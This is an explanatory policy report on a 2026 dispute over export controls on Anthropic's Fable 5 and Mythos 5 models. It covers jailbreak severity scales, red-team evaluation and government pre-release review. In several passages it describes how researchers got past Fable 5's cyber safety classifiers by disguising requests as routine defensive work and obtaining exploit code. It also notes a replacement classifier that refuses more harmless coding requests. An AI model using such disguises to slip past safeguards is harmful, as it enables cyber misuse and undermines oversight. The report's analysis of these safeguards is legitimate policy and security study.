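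Suppose someone finds a way of phrasing requests that lowers their scores by 20 points. A search for simple vulnerabilities drops from 45 to 25 and gets through. A request for ransomware drops from 95 to 75, and the classifier still blocks it. These numbers are invented, and a real trick might lower some scores much more than others, but the example illustrates why a model with a wide safety margin can have many jailbreaks that unlock very little.

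Anthropic calls a jailbreak minor if it gets only into the safety margin. If a narrow jailbreak unlocks something the classifiers exist to stop, it is called a narrow harmful jailbreak. Anthropic typically rates the severity of these as low to moderate, because the attacker can't do much else with them. The company is most concerned about universal jailbreaks.

Anthropic classifies every Fable 5 jailbreak reported by June 30 as minor. For the vulnerabilities in Amazon's report, this fits the July list if other models can also find them. The exploit demonstration fits less clearly, because Anthropic lists exploit development as high-risk dual use and says it blocks automatic exploit generation, with no exception for exploits that weaker models can also write. By Anthropic's own categories, the demonstration looks like a narrow harmful jailbreak, although a mild one. Anthropic could answer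 that a script for checking a patch is not what it meant by exploit development, but it has not made that distinction.

### Scoring the Amazon finding

When Lutnick sent his letter, the AI industry had no agreed way to rate how bad a jailbreak was. On June 30 Anthropic proposed one, which it was drafting with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners. It scores a jailbreak on four criteria, which the table applies to the Amazon finding based on public accounts.

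| Criterion | What raises the score | The Amazon finding |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | The attacker gets well beyond what existing tools offer | Zero, if Anthropic's comparison is right |
| Breadth | The technique works on many targets and kinds of attack | Fairly low: several vulnerabilities, but only one exploit demonstration |
| Ease of weaponization | Turning the technique into an attack takes little effort | Low: several manual steps, and no attack on a real target |
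| Discoverability | The technique is public or easy to find | High: Anthropic called it relatively simple, and it was public within days |

The early July version, which Mitchell (2026) reported on July 4 in *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks*, turns these scores into a single rating. The Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale runs from CJS-0 ("Informational") to CJS-4 ("Critical"), and each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. An assessor adds up the four scores to get a provisional level, and may then raise it but not lower it.

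A jailbreak that scores zero for capability gain is rated CJS-0, however easy it is to find or use. On Anthropic's evidence, the Amazon finding would therefore rate CJS-0 despite its high score for discoverability. If an assessor found even a small capability gain, the other three scores would count and the rating could rise.

Anthropic illustrates the rule with Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used logging software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that let a model discover Log4Shell at that time would have been serious, assuming no other tool could find it. The same jailbreak would rate CJS-0 today because every security scanner detects the flaw. The publicly recorded flaws in Amazon's test resemble Log4Shell today. No scanner has a record of the flaws the researchers planted themselves, so the rating for those depends on how well other models find them.

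Moussouris's argument would support a higher rating. An assessor may raise the level if a jailbreak exploits a basic capability that will take a long time to patch, and she wrote that nobody could meaningfully fix this one. Anthropic would reply that within weeks it had a classifier that blocked the specific technique more than 99% of the time.

Anthropic had an obvious conflict of interest when it drafted the scale, because it did so after the order and the rule about zero capability gain repeats its own defense. That doesn't make the rule wrong, since a bypass that gives attackers nothing new should not be an emergency. But it matters who does the scoring. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, support the CJS scale but object that AI developers usually grade jailbreaks of their own models, often by unpublished standards, and have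 reason to understate their severity. They want an independent organization to do the grading.

Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* compares the proposal with the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which security teams have used for about two decades to rate software flaws. In November the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group whose members include Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, proposed a similar system. It grades jailbreaks by capability gain, scope and ease of deployment, according to Ferreira's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* (2026).

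### What the bypass released

An outside laboratory could test what Amazon's bypass gave an attacker by giving the same code to Fable 5 with the bypass, Mythos 5 without classifiers, and several widely available models. Some of the code should contain serious unpublished flaws. Each model should get the same budget and no hints, and experts should judge the answers without knowing which model wrote them. If the bypassed Fable 5 did about as well as Mythos 5 and clearly better than the others, the bypass would have given attackers the capability officials feared. An attacker would have gained nothing new from the bypass if Fable 5 did no better than the widely available models.

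Anthropic's comparison is a partial version of this test, and it suggests that the bypass released nothing new. The government has not published a competing result, though its staff spent two weeks reviewing the evidence with Anthropic. The government may also have classified evidence. Based on the public evidence, Amazon's technique probably gave attackers little or nothing they couldn't already get.

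Some officials might consider that comparison irrelevant. Hoefer distinguishes between controlling a model because it adds to what adversaries can already do and controlling it because it has a sensitive capability, regardless of who else has it. He takes the second approach seriously because nobody can take a capability back once it has spread, and a government that waits for proof may act too late.

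But the administration did not apply that approach consistently. If finding and exploiting vulnerabilities were enough to justify a control, GPT-5.5 would have needed a license too. The official who spoke to Axios explained the difference by saying that Mythos had set a bar the other models did not surpass. By that standard, officials needed to know whether the bypass had released abilities above the bar, and Anthropic's comparison is directly relevant to that question.

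### What the bypass implied about the safeguards as a whole

Anthropic told officials that the bypass did not demonstrate a flaw in Fable 5's safety systems, according to Axios. Its comparison with other models can't establish that, because a bypass that produced only harmless, freely available information might also work for dangerous requests. Officials made the opposite mistake when they treated the bypass as proof that it would work for those requests.

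According to CyberScoop, officials reasoned that if American researchers could jailbreak the model, foreign adversaries could too. That is a fair inference about this bypass, especially since Amazon's chief executive raised it only two days after the public launch. The inference is much weaker for a universal jailbreak. Anthropic had predicted many minor jailbreaks, so finding one quickly was not strong evidence that a major one was close.

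Better evidence about the safeguards as a whole would include how much time and money skilled attackers need to find a universal jailbreak, how quickly Anthropic's monitoring would detect someone using it, and how long a repair would take. The monitoring matters because Anthropic assumed in its plan that some attacks would get past the classifiers. The company keeps Fable 5 customers' data for 30 days, partly to investigate such attacks.

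The best public evidence on what a jailbreak costs came after the order. On July 29 the research nonprofit FAR.AI published *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), which tested how much an attacker would have to spend to reliably jailbreak each of four leading models into helping with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. FAR.AI did not find a reliable jailbreak for Fable 5 or OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, but it jailbroke Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro for less than $300 each.

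This result is favorable to Fable 5, and it came from outside Anthropic. But FAR.AI published it four weeks after Anthropic put Fable 5 back online with the new classifier, so it can't show how well the original safeguards would have worked. Passing such a test also doesn't guarantee that a model is secure. A few days later, Barton-Cooper and FAR.AI's head, Gleave, wrote that researchers had found a universal jailbreak that got GPT-5.6 Sol to help with cyberattacks.

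Researchers can also measure how often a model complies with a fixed set of harmful requests. Oathout, Rodriguez and Masciangioli (2026) tested models on 1,849 such requests in *How to Red Team an AI Model for Cyber Misuse*. The leading open-weight model gave a prohibited answer 44% of the time, while every closed frontier model stayed under 16% and the best two under 1%. These rates make models easy to compare, but a determined attacker will also try requests outside the fixed set.

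They also recommend scoring the user's request separately from the model's response, which would have helped in June. The researchers' request looked like ordinary defensive work, and any danger lay in the response. Reviewers would have agreed with Moussouris if they looked only at the request, but would have worried more if they looked only at the exploit code, at least until they learned that Haiku 4.5 could write it too.

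The most useful test on June 12 would have been to try Amazon's technique on requests further from the safety margin: a complex vulnerability that other models can't find, an exploit for it, then something from the prohibited list. If the technique had worked on those, Sacks's description of a cyber weapon would have been close to the truth, and taking Fable 5 offline would have been easy to defend. If it had failed on all of them, it would have been a minor jailbreak of the kind Anthropic had told everyone to expect. The government has never said whether anyone ran such a test before Lutnick signed the letter.

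## How a ban on foreign users became a worldwide shutdown, and how it ended

Anthropic already had tools to cut off most users outside the United States. But the order also covered foreign nationals inside the country, through the deemed-export rule, so Anthropic switched off both models for everyone.

A company that hosts a model knows each user's account, usually a payment card, and a rough location from their internet address, but none of these reveals nationality. A student in Ohio with an American bank card could be an Indian citizen on a student visa, and Anthropic would have needed a license to let her use Fable 5. Anthropic later said that it "had no reliable way to verify nationality in real-time".

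Anthropic also had no time to build one, because the order took effect immediately. Users had lost Fable 5 by about 10 p.m., according to Axios, so even the crudest form of compliance took more than four hours. Getting licenses was not a realistic alternative because, as the law firm Steptoe points out, Anthropic would have needed them to cover every affected foreign national.

### Resellers and indirect users

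Many people used Fable 5 through another company. Amazon, Google and Microsoft offered it on their cloud platforms, and GitHub (2026) had added it to Copilot, its coding assistant for code editors, the web and phones. Copilot users had accounts with GitHub, so Anthropic knew even less about them than about its own customers. On June 12 GitHub suspended Fable 5 in every Copilot product but kept the other Claude models available.

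Some users reached the models only through a customer's own software. If a bank in Chicago built an internal assistant on Fable 5 and a contractor in Manila asked it to summarize a loan agreement, Anthropic would see only a request from the bank's American server. Greenberg Traurig warned customers that a foreign employee could reach a controlled model through internal tools or autonomous agents. The firm advised them to look for forgotten programs that still called Fable 5 or Mythos 5 under another name, and to keep records of when they had cut off access.

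### What a narrower restriction would have needed

With more time, Anthropic could have asked users for identity documents. A passport would not be enough, because export law does not treat green-card holders or refugees as foreign persons. This distinction confused people in June, when a rumor spread that the order had locked AI researcher Andrej Karpathy out of his own company's models because he was not American. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's Top AI Scientist Locked Out* explained that he has a green card.

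Even a good check would make many mistakes at this scale. As an invented example, suppose a provider has 10 million users in the United States, 500,000 of them foreign persons, and its check is right 99% of the time. It would let in 5,000 foreign persons, each a possible violation, and turn away 95,000 people who were entitled to use the model. The provider would also have to collect and protect millions of identity documents. Anthropic had already said that keeping Fable 5 customers' data for 30 days carried "real costs" with customers, and many of them would presumably object more strongly to handing over a passport.

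Anthropic could instead have asked businesses to certify that only eligible staff would use the model. American employers check immigration documents when they hire, so they have information about their workers that Anthropic lacks. Companies with Copilot's business plans also had to turn on Fable 5 before their staff could use it, and GitHub could have asked for the certification then. But certification would not have helped individual subscribers, and a front company could have lied. It would also have excluded most foreign businesses because, as Harvard Law Review notes, the legal definition of a foreign person includes companies not incorporated in the United States.

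Certification would also divide teams. Camille Stewart Gloster, a former deputy national cyber director, said in Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic's AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* (2026) that a blunt restriction could "fracture teams, and push workarounds into less transparent channels". For example, an engineer without access could ask a colleague who has it to enter prompts for her, and the provider's logs would record the colleague as the user.

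Blocking countries is the quickest option. Anthropic already blocked users in adversary countries and could have extended the block to everywhere outside the United States. Users can get around such a block with a virtual private network, which makes their traffic appear to come from somewhere else. The block would also have missed foreign people inside the United States, such as the student in Ohio, so it would not have complied with the letter. If Lutnick's order had exempted them, Anthropic could probably have kept Fable 5 running for American customers that night.

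Anthropic could also have restricted what everyone could do with the model. Until it fixed the bypass, it could have sent every cybersecurity request to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8, not just those its classifiers flagged. Defenders would have lost Fable 5's help, but people abroad using it for unrelated work, such as translation, would not have been affected. A wider filter might still have missed some disguised requests, because Amazon's researchers had gotten past the classifiers by making a request look like ordinary work. This restriction also would not have complied with the order, because Lutnick required a license for the models themselves, regardless of use.

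### What customers and staff lost

Most subscribers lost little, since they had used Fable 5 for only about three days. Anthropic offered partial refunds to people who had upgraded after the launch and then canceled, according to Happy Mag's *A Four-Day Fable*. Tech Jack Solutions' *AI Models News* (2026), citing Forbes, reports that the offer covered upgrades from June 9 to June 14 and required customers to cancel by June 20.

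Greenberg Traurig advised businesses that had built the model into their products to check their data-handling rules, promises to customers and testing procedures before switching to another model. These checks might take a company in a regulated industry days, even if its programmers could make the change in minutes.

The security teams with access to Mythos lost a stronger tool, which Gloster said many of them had been using to find vulnerabilities and test their defenses. Parts of the National Security Agency (NSA) lost access to Mythos 5, according to Defense One's *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits* (2026). A US official told a journalist at *The Economist* that the agency's red teams, which attack its own networks to find weaknesses, had been authorized to use Mythos only through Project Glasswing. The NSA may have kept earlier versions, and it is unclear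 how much work stopped.

The NSA, which is not a foreign person, lost access to the model only because Anthropic had to switch it off for everyone. One stated aim of the order was to give the government time to harden its own systems, but the order took the newest model away from some of the people doing that work.

The order covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. Axios reported that many of the company's foreign-born workers needed its models for their jobs, though some would have been exempt as citizens or green-card holders. According to NDTV's summary of a *New York Times* report, the sudden warning caused panic, and staff wondered whether it would affect Anthropic's plans to go public. Nearly a week later, many still had little idea why the government had acted. Anthropic has not said publicly how many employees lost access or what work stopped, so the effect on its research is unknown.

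### The June 26 exemptions

Lutnick sent the June 26 letter to Tom Brown, Anthropic's chief compute officer, instead of to Amodei. Semafor, which broke the story, reported that Lutnick had cleared more than 100 US institutions, including major companies and government agencies, to use Mythos 5. DW describes them as a small group of American cybersecurity firms, which is too narrow.

Lutnick exempted the listed organizations along with their foreign employees, which avoided the problem of checking nationality. A bank on the list did not have to separate its foreign engineers from the rest, and Anthropic only had to know which organization an account belonged to. This works for a hundred or so vetted institutions with their own security departments, but not for the general public.

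The list also left out Anthropic's partners abroad. By June, Glasswing had grown to roughly 150 organizations in more than 15 countries, according to Defense One. Lutnick reserved the right to change the list "at any time", Axios reported, so approved organizations could not rely on keeping access.

The exemption covered only Mythos 5, so from June 26 a Canadian engineer at Anthropic could use that model, which had no cybersecurity classifiers, but not Fable 5, which had them. One justification is that Commerce was judging users rather than models, and a known employee is a smaller risk than an anonymous subscriber. But that reasoning also supports letting the same engineer use Fable 5, the safer model.

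### The replacement classifier

To restore public access to Fable 5, Anthropic trained a new safety classifier to recognize the behavior in Amazon's report. Anthropic says in its post that the classifier blocks the technique in over 99% of cases, though CyberScoop's *US lifting export control restrictions on Anthropic's Mythos, Fable* gives the figure as 99.9%.

The difference matters if an attacker can keep trying. If 1% of independent attempts succeed, someone who tries 100 times has a 63% chance of getting through at least once. If 0.1% succeed, the chance is about 10%. Real attempts are not independent, and Anthropic's monitoring might catch someone who tries the same trick a hundred times. Anthropic also says the few answers that get through may not be detailed enough to help an attacker. The figure covers only this technique, so it is weak evidence of how the classifier would handle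 a new one.

When the classifier blocks a request, Anthropic notifies the user and Opus 4.8 answers instead. But Opus 4.8 matched Fable 5's results in Anthropic's comparison, so an attacker using Amazon's technique might get much the same help from it, unless its safeguards block the request too. If the comparison is right, the new classifier removed very little risk.

Anthropic acknowledged that the classifier flags programmers' harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging, but it did not say how much more often. Some security professionals had complained before the order that Fable 5 was hard to use for defensive work, and CyberScoop expected the change to make it even harder. CAISI tested both the old and new safeguards, but Anthropic reported its verdict only on their strength, not on needless refusals.

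### The terms of June 30

Lutnick's June 30 letter removed the license requirement for both models. According to Cyber Security News (2026), he relied on BIS's updated evaluation of the risk that the models would be diverted, and on Anthropic's promises to look for and fix security risks, to work with the government on protocols for Mythos, Fable and future models, and to report malicious activity.

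The new classifier was a response to the bypass, but Lutnick's legal argument had been about foreign military intelligence. People around the world could use Fable 5 again the day after he withdrew the controls. Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026) noted that it was still unclear what Anthropic had changed, particularly to prevent access by foreign nationals. Commerce seems to have accepted a better filter and closer cooperation instead of keeping foreigners out. That was probably sensible, since no one had found a workable way to keep them out, but it makes the original ban on every foreign user harder to justify.

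Anthropic published a longer list of commitments the same day. It said the list combined existing work with new proposals but did not say which were which, so the right-hand column of this table is based on how Anthropic worded each commitment.

| Commitment | Already happening | Apparently new |
|---|---|---|
| Government access before release | Nearly two years of joint work on pre-release testing, including tests of Fable 5's safeguards | Broader early access, with Anthropic staff assigned to help the testers |
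| Information about jailbreaks and misuse | Published reports on threats | Quick notice to officials, early copies of those reports, and new safeguards for the government to test |
| Joint research | Some work with government partners on AI security | Dedicated teams and a "significant" allocation of computing power |
| A common industry standard | Talks with officials about the approach in the June 2 executive order | Help with a voluntary standard for all frontier developers |

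Anthropic also promised to join a software vulnerability clearinghouse that President Trump's June 2 order had set up before the dispute began. Separately, it opened a program for outside researchers to report cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5 and said it was creating a team to watch for such reports around the clock.

In the letter, Lutnick kept the right to reimpose the license requirement if circumstances changed or "should Anthropic fail to adhere to its commitments", Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman reported. Some of the commitments are vague, such as the one to work "diligently" on protocols, and Lutnick did not publish a test for deciding whether Anthropic had broken one.

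Subscribers got back somewhat less access than they had lost. Anthropic included Fable 5 in most paid plans only through July 7, for up to half of a user's weekly limit, and planned to charge separately after that. It extended the period to July 12 after complaints, according to Android Authority's *Fable 5's second act on Claude ends today* (2026). Anthropic chose this restriction itself, and the government did not require it.

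### What the 18 days changed

Supporters of the order can argue that pressure worked. Anthropic kept both models running until the order arrived, but less than three weeks later it had blocked the technique and promised the government more access and staff. Commerce spokesman Benno Kass presented the speed as an achievement and told Semafor that the department had "worked diligently" to protect both security and American leadership in AI. Isaac Harris, head of the nonprofit Frontier Security Institute, told Reuters that there now appeared to be a process for setting standards for US models.

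The order probably made the classifier arrive sooner. Anthropic considered the bypass minor, so without the order it might have left the technique working for weeks. But the classifier is the least valuable of the gains, because it probably removed little risk.

Better access for government testers could be worth much more, especially for more capable future models, but it is harder to credit the order with that. Anthropic says that by June 30 it had been working with the government for ten weeks on the approach in the executive order, which means the work began about two months before the shutdown. Officials might have gotten similar promises without taking the models offline, though perhaps more slowly and with fewer staff and less computing power committed.

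Critics argue that the government gave up a lot for small improvements. Bove (2026) wrote in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* that the models' return effectively restored the status quo from before the order, apart from the closer cooperation. Christopher Padilla, who ran export administration at Commerce under President George W. Bush, welcomed the end of the controls but wrote on LinkedIn that the episode showed "the risks of ad hoc, transactional policymaking".

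Nobody has published a full account of the costs, but FutureSearch, a forecasting company, estimated how the ban affected Anthropic's planned stock market listing. After the controls ended, its pessimistic estimate of Anthropic's value 90 days after listing rose from about $627 billion to about $720 billion, while its middle estimate stayed near $1.1 trillion. It judged that half to three-quarters of the damage to its worst-case forecasts had been undone. These are model estimates, not measured losses, but they suggest investors had more reason to worry about a repeat than about 18 days of lost sales.

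The effect on trust is the most uncertain. A cyber law expert told Bloomberg Government that other developers might stop volunteering for government tests if they thought mistaken results could lead to such drastic action. Anthropic responded by cooperating more, but it was preparing to sell shares to the public and, as Bove notes, had good reason to avoid open hostility with an administration that could switch off its models.

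A developer in a weaker position might cooperate for the same reason, but be less candid. The order came one day after Amazon took its findings to officials, and Anthropic has now promised to send officials the same kind of information about its own models. Anthropic will find that promise easier to keep if it can predict how the government will respond to a minor jailbreak. The severity scale it is drafting with other companies could help, but only if Commerce agrees to use it.

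## Government review before release, backed by the threat of export controls

Ten days before Lutnick wrote to Anthropic, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which set out a plan for the government to examine powerful models before their launch. Participation was voluntary for developers, and officially it still is. But after June 12, a developer that declined had to consider whether BIS might send it a letter too.

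### The June 2 executive order

Most of the order concerns the defense of government computer systems, which the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) also puts first. Section 3 applies to new "covered frontier models", meaning models whose cyber abilities exceed a certain threshold. The text in the Federal Register gave the Treasury, the NSA and the government's civilian cyber defense agency 60 days to build a classified test of those abilities and set the threshold. The NSA's director decides whether a model exceeds it, after consulting other officials.

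Commerce has only a consulting role, through the head of its standards institute. The order does not mention BIS or export controls.

A developer training a model that it expects to be good at hacking can ask the government whether the model is covered. If it is, the developer can give officials access for up to 30 days, under rules on confidentiality, security and intellectual property. The developer and the government also choose trusted partners together, who get the model early. The order doesn't name these partners or set criteria for choosing them, beyond the aims of promoting "secure innovation" and protecting critical infrastructure. Another section lists rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities among the organizations that might get access to covered models.

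Under the order, the 30 days come before the developer plans to release the model to "other trusted partners". Many summaries, including one by the law firm King & Spalding, instead describe them as a period before public release. The order doesn't limit how long trusted partners may have the model before the public does. A developer that gave officials access on September 1 and partners access on October 1 could comply with the order without having released the model to the public by December.

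EDUCAUSE's *President Trump Signs Executive Order on AI Innovation and Cybersecurity* says that a draft of the order had a 90-day review window, which officials cut to 30 days after industry representatives argued that it would slow their releases. Officials also debated how much power to claim. According to Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026), in May some officials wanted a system that would give the government first access to new models but would not block their release. Commerce announced testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI the same month.

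The order is close to that weaker version. Section 3(c) provides that nothing in the section authorizes a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". King & Spalding also quote a social media post in which the White House denied conducting oversight of AI models, saying that such oversight would have "chilling effects on free speech and innovation".

The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* calls the June 12 controls a "stark contradiction" of section 3(c). The controls contradict the spirit of that section but probably not its text, because it limits only what section 3 authorizes, and Lutnick relied on other powers, which section 5 expressly leaves intact. Under section 5, the order also creates no rights anyone can enforce against the government, so a developer can't sue it for breaking a promise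 to keep the process voluntary.

### The unpublished framework

The White House announced on August 3 that it had finished the voluntary framework by the deadline. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). Trump had ordered that the cyber test be classified, but not the framework, which officials still decided to keep private.

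Most public information about the framework's contents comes from people who attended White House briefings the next day. As they described it in Axios' *Scoop* (2026), the framework differs from the order in two ways. It covers models with state-of-the-art capabilities and "national security risks", which could include risks unrelated to hacking. It also covers only closed models, a restriction absent from the order. The sources said neither "state-of-the-art" nor "national security risk" was clearly defined.

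During the 30 days, the model would stay in a high-security environment, with limits on which employees could use it and detailed logs of who did. The review would involve several officials rather than a single office. The government encouraged companies to submit models that were nearly ready for release. Testing a nearly finished model is more realistic, because a developer may still change an early version a great deal. But if officials find a serious problem this late, the developer has little time to fix it before the planned launch.

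The exclusion of open-weight models is harder to defend. Published weights can't be recalled, so review before release matters most for the models the framework leaves out. One practical defense is that many of the leading open-weight models are Chinese, and their developers would be unlikely to volunteer for review. "This was never going to be the right tool for Kimi K3 or Qwen," Joseph Hoefer of the lobbying firm Monument Advocacy said in Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026). That defense doesn't justify exempting American developers of capable open-weight models. *SCOOP* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that officials told companies at the briefings that they were considering an extension to open-weight models.

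Companies that attended the briefing could not scan or photograph the final document, so they have to rely on memory. Axios' *Scoop* (2026), published on September 9, adds that the framework has no process for publicly reporting harm that a model causes before its release. A breach at Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, had just drawn attention to that gap. On October 13, Conner (2026) wrote in *The Many Open Questions* that the framework was still unpublished, and that it was unclear which models it covered and whether it stopped developers from sharing models with foreign governments.

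Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) report in *The strongest AI bills yet* that a White House body called the SI Force has since also told frontier developers to hire external safety auditors by December 31.

### The limited preview of GPT-5.6

The clearest example of officials changing a launch came before the framework was finished. On June 26, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to what it called "a small group of trusted partners whose participation has been shared with the government". OpenAI said in its notice, which the Center for American Progress quotes, that the government had requested this. Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, introduced the announcement as "bad news" and wrote that OpenAI had been planning an open launch, so the request changed the company's plans rather than just approving a gradual release it already wanted.

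According to HSF Kramer's summary of the press reports, the government wanted to limit access while it evaluated "certain security concerns", which the summary does not specify. On July 8, Axios reported that the administration had given OpenAI the "green light" for a broad launch. The hold had lasted about 12 days.

This 12-day delay occurred when the trusted partners already had the model and only the public was waiting. The order sets no time limit for that stage. The 30-day rule did not apply, so the delay does not prove that the process works quickly.

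It is also unclear how much say the government had over the partners. OpenAI wrote that it had shared their participation with the government, which could mean that officials approved each name or only received a list. Lutnick's control over Anthropic's partners was clearer, because he chose which institutions could use Mythos 5 in his letter of the same day. Both companies' newest models were thus limited to small groups known to the government, Anthropic's because of a legal order and OpenAI's because the company had agreed to a request.

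### How the voluntary process acquires force

The order gives the government no power to compel a developer to take part. When Representative Ami Bera raised this problem at the July hearing, Kessler replied that BIS has "tools at our disposal" to restrict a model's spread, and that developers who stay outside the order's process now know this, according to S&P Global.

That is a warning from the head of the bureau that had imposed export controls on Anthropic's models a month earlier. Anthropic's case showed that a developer can lose its American customers as well as its foreign ones because of a private letter. The developer would have little chance of overturning the letter in court.

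A company would have reasons to take the warning seriously beyond the length of the June shutdown. If length were all that mattered, a developer in a hypothetical case with a 10% chance of an 18-day shutdown would launch rather than accept a 12-day hold, because it would lose only 1.8 days on average. But no developer can know in advance that a control will last only 18 days, since Lutnick's had no end date. A shutdown also interrupts customers who have started to depend on the model, while a delayed launch only makes them wait. A company that is about to raise money, or that sells to the government, has even more to lose. A source familiar with the discussions told Axios that the framework relies on companies wanting to be in the government's "good graces".

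Kessler's warning has limits, because refusing to join a voluntary program is not a legal ground for an export control. BIS would still have to find a risk that its regulations cover. Officials might reach that finding more easily if they had never tested the model and had to rely only on the developer's description of its safeguards.

Cooperation does not guarantee protection from export controls either. HSF Kramer notes that Anthropic had given the government a preview of its model before the launch and worked with it to reduce risks. Lutnick imposed the controls anyway. A developer that submits its model can reasonably hope for an earlier warning and more consideration of its arguments, but the order guarantees neither.

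Critics on the left and right call this arrangement de facto licensing. Conner, who also wrote the Center for American Progress article, argues that the steps together amount to a licensing regime, though no single step created one. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, told Semafor that the administration was concocting a "behind-closed-doors de facto licensing regime" that was more arbitrary than the Biden administration's approach.

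The phrase describes the GPT-5.6 launch fairly well, because OpenAI waited until officials were satisfied, but it overstates the law. Under a real licensing system, releasing a model without permission is illegal from the start. OpenAI could lawfully have launched GPT-5.6 to everyone on June 26, and the government would then have had to decide whether to issue an order and defend it politically. Many companies may never test that difference, but a developer with good lawyers and a model of ordinary ability might.

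### Launches after GPT-5.6

The government's role in later launches is harder to determine. Its role in the GPT-5.6 launch is known largely because OpenAI announced it. The executive order does not require a developer or the government to disclose a review, so outsiders may be unable to tell a model that officials examined for a month from one they never saw.

In *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, published on November 9, Anthropic made Fable 5.2 generally available and invited organizations in cybersecurity and biomedical research to apply for Mythos 5.2. This split is not by itself evidence that the government pressed for another staged release, because Anthropic had already split its June launch in a similar way before Commerce imposed any control. The government probably did some testing, since Anthropic had promised officials broader early access to its models in June,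 but that would not mean it asked the company to delay a release.

GPT-6, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 are publicly available, so officials did not ultimately keep them off the market. That does not show whether officials tested them first or asked for a later date. Hashim and colleagues wrote in December that requiring approval before release would in effect formalize the administration's current approach. This suggests that GPT-5.6 was not an isolated case, but the description is too general to show what happened to a particular model.

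Reuters reported on September 28 that OpenAI had dropped its planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Saachi Jain, the company's safety chief, said the model fell short of company standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. By her account, OpenAI was applying its own rules, so counting the decision as a government delay would exaggerate the effect of the review process. It would also hide the fact that developers sometimes stop a launch without official pressure.

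### Bills that would let the government block a release

By early December, members of Congress had made three major proposals on frontier models. According to Hashim and colleagues, all three would create a new regulator in the Commerce Department to evaluate advanced AI and would give the government power to block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws.

| | FRONTIER Act | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act |
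|---|---|---|---|
| Main sponsors | Rep. Lori Trahan | Sen. Adam Schiff | Reps. Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy |
| Stage in early December 2026 | Revised version of a July bill | Introduced December 3 | Discussion draft |
| Decision-maker | New Commerce regulator | New Commerce regulator | New Commerce regulator |
| Power over releases | Can block dangerous models | Must approve advanced models before release | Can block dangerous models |
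| Other main feature | No binding federal safety standards | A full licensing system | Government evaluators inside AI companies |

Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the first version of the FRONTIER Act on July 23 with Jay Obernolte, a Republican. That version would have required large developers to undergo independent audits and publish transparency reports, according to the Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*. Trahan's revised version is the least prescriptive of the three.

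Maloy is the only Republican backer of the SAFE AI Act. She, Jacobs and Beyer published an outline of the bill on November 19 (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). Their draft would make developers liable when a model takes unintended actions that harm third parties, and would let the government require limits on how fast AI capabilities grow. Hashim and colleagues report that most of its measures would take 18 months to start, so if Congress passed it on January 1, 2027, most would begin in July 2028.

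The MONITOR Act differs from the others in what triggers the government's power. An approval requirement applies whenever a developer plans to release an advanced model, however safe, while a power to block applies only once officials find that a model is dangerous. If a regulator with too few testers takes four months to review a harmless model, an approval requirement keeps the model off the market during that time, while a power to block lets the developer launch it. However, a power to block would also let a developer launch a dangerous model if the regulator was slow to recognize the danger.

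A deadline therefore matters most in a licensing system. Congress could treat a model as approved if the regulator has not decided within, say, 45 days. Developers would welcome the certainty, but an overworked regulator might then approve models by default. Congress could instead let the regulator extend the deadline once if it gives written reasons, which a court could examine.

The right to appeal would matter under any of the three. Courts could review a new regulator's decisions under the APA unless Congress exempted them, as it exempted export controls. The Center for American Progress accepts that presidents may need a temporary power to restrict a model, but it wants Congress to require disclosure, guarantee access to the courts and possibly give itself the power to override a restriction.

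Other legislators have proposed narrower or different powers. Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026) describes a House bill, sponsored by Ted Lieu, that would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to shut down a model in certain emergencies. Of these proposals, it most closely resembles what Commerce did in June, although Commerce only restricted foreign access and Anthropic carried out the shutdown. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that Senate negotiators were working on a draft that would impose a duty of care on AI companies, let the government block unsafe models, and override state AI laws.

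### Speed, secrecy and equal treatment

The clear advantage of informal review is that it is already in place. Officials wrote the framework in two months, and they had already dealt with GPT-5.6 by then. Legislation is slower, and the SAFE AI Act's main provisions would start only after an 18-month delay. Epoch AI estimated Mythos Preview's lead at about seven months, so rivals might reach the same abilities well before those provisions started.

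An informal process is also easier to adjust. If ordinary models become as good at hacking as Mythos Preview, the NSA can raise its threshold without waiting for a vote. Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI governance organization Fathom, also wanted flexibility, but through legislation. In a statement endorsing the FRONTIER Act, published by Capitol Releases, he argued that "trying to write the perfect rules and freezing them in place won't work". He wanted a law that relies on independent verifiers, so that testing methods can change while the legal duties stay the same.

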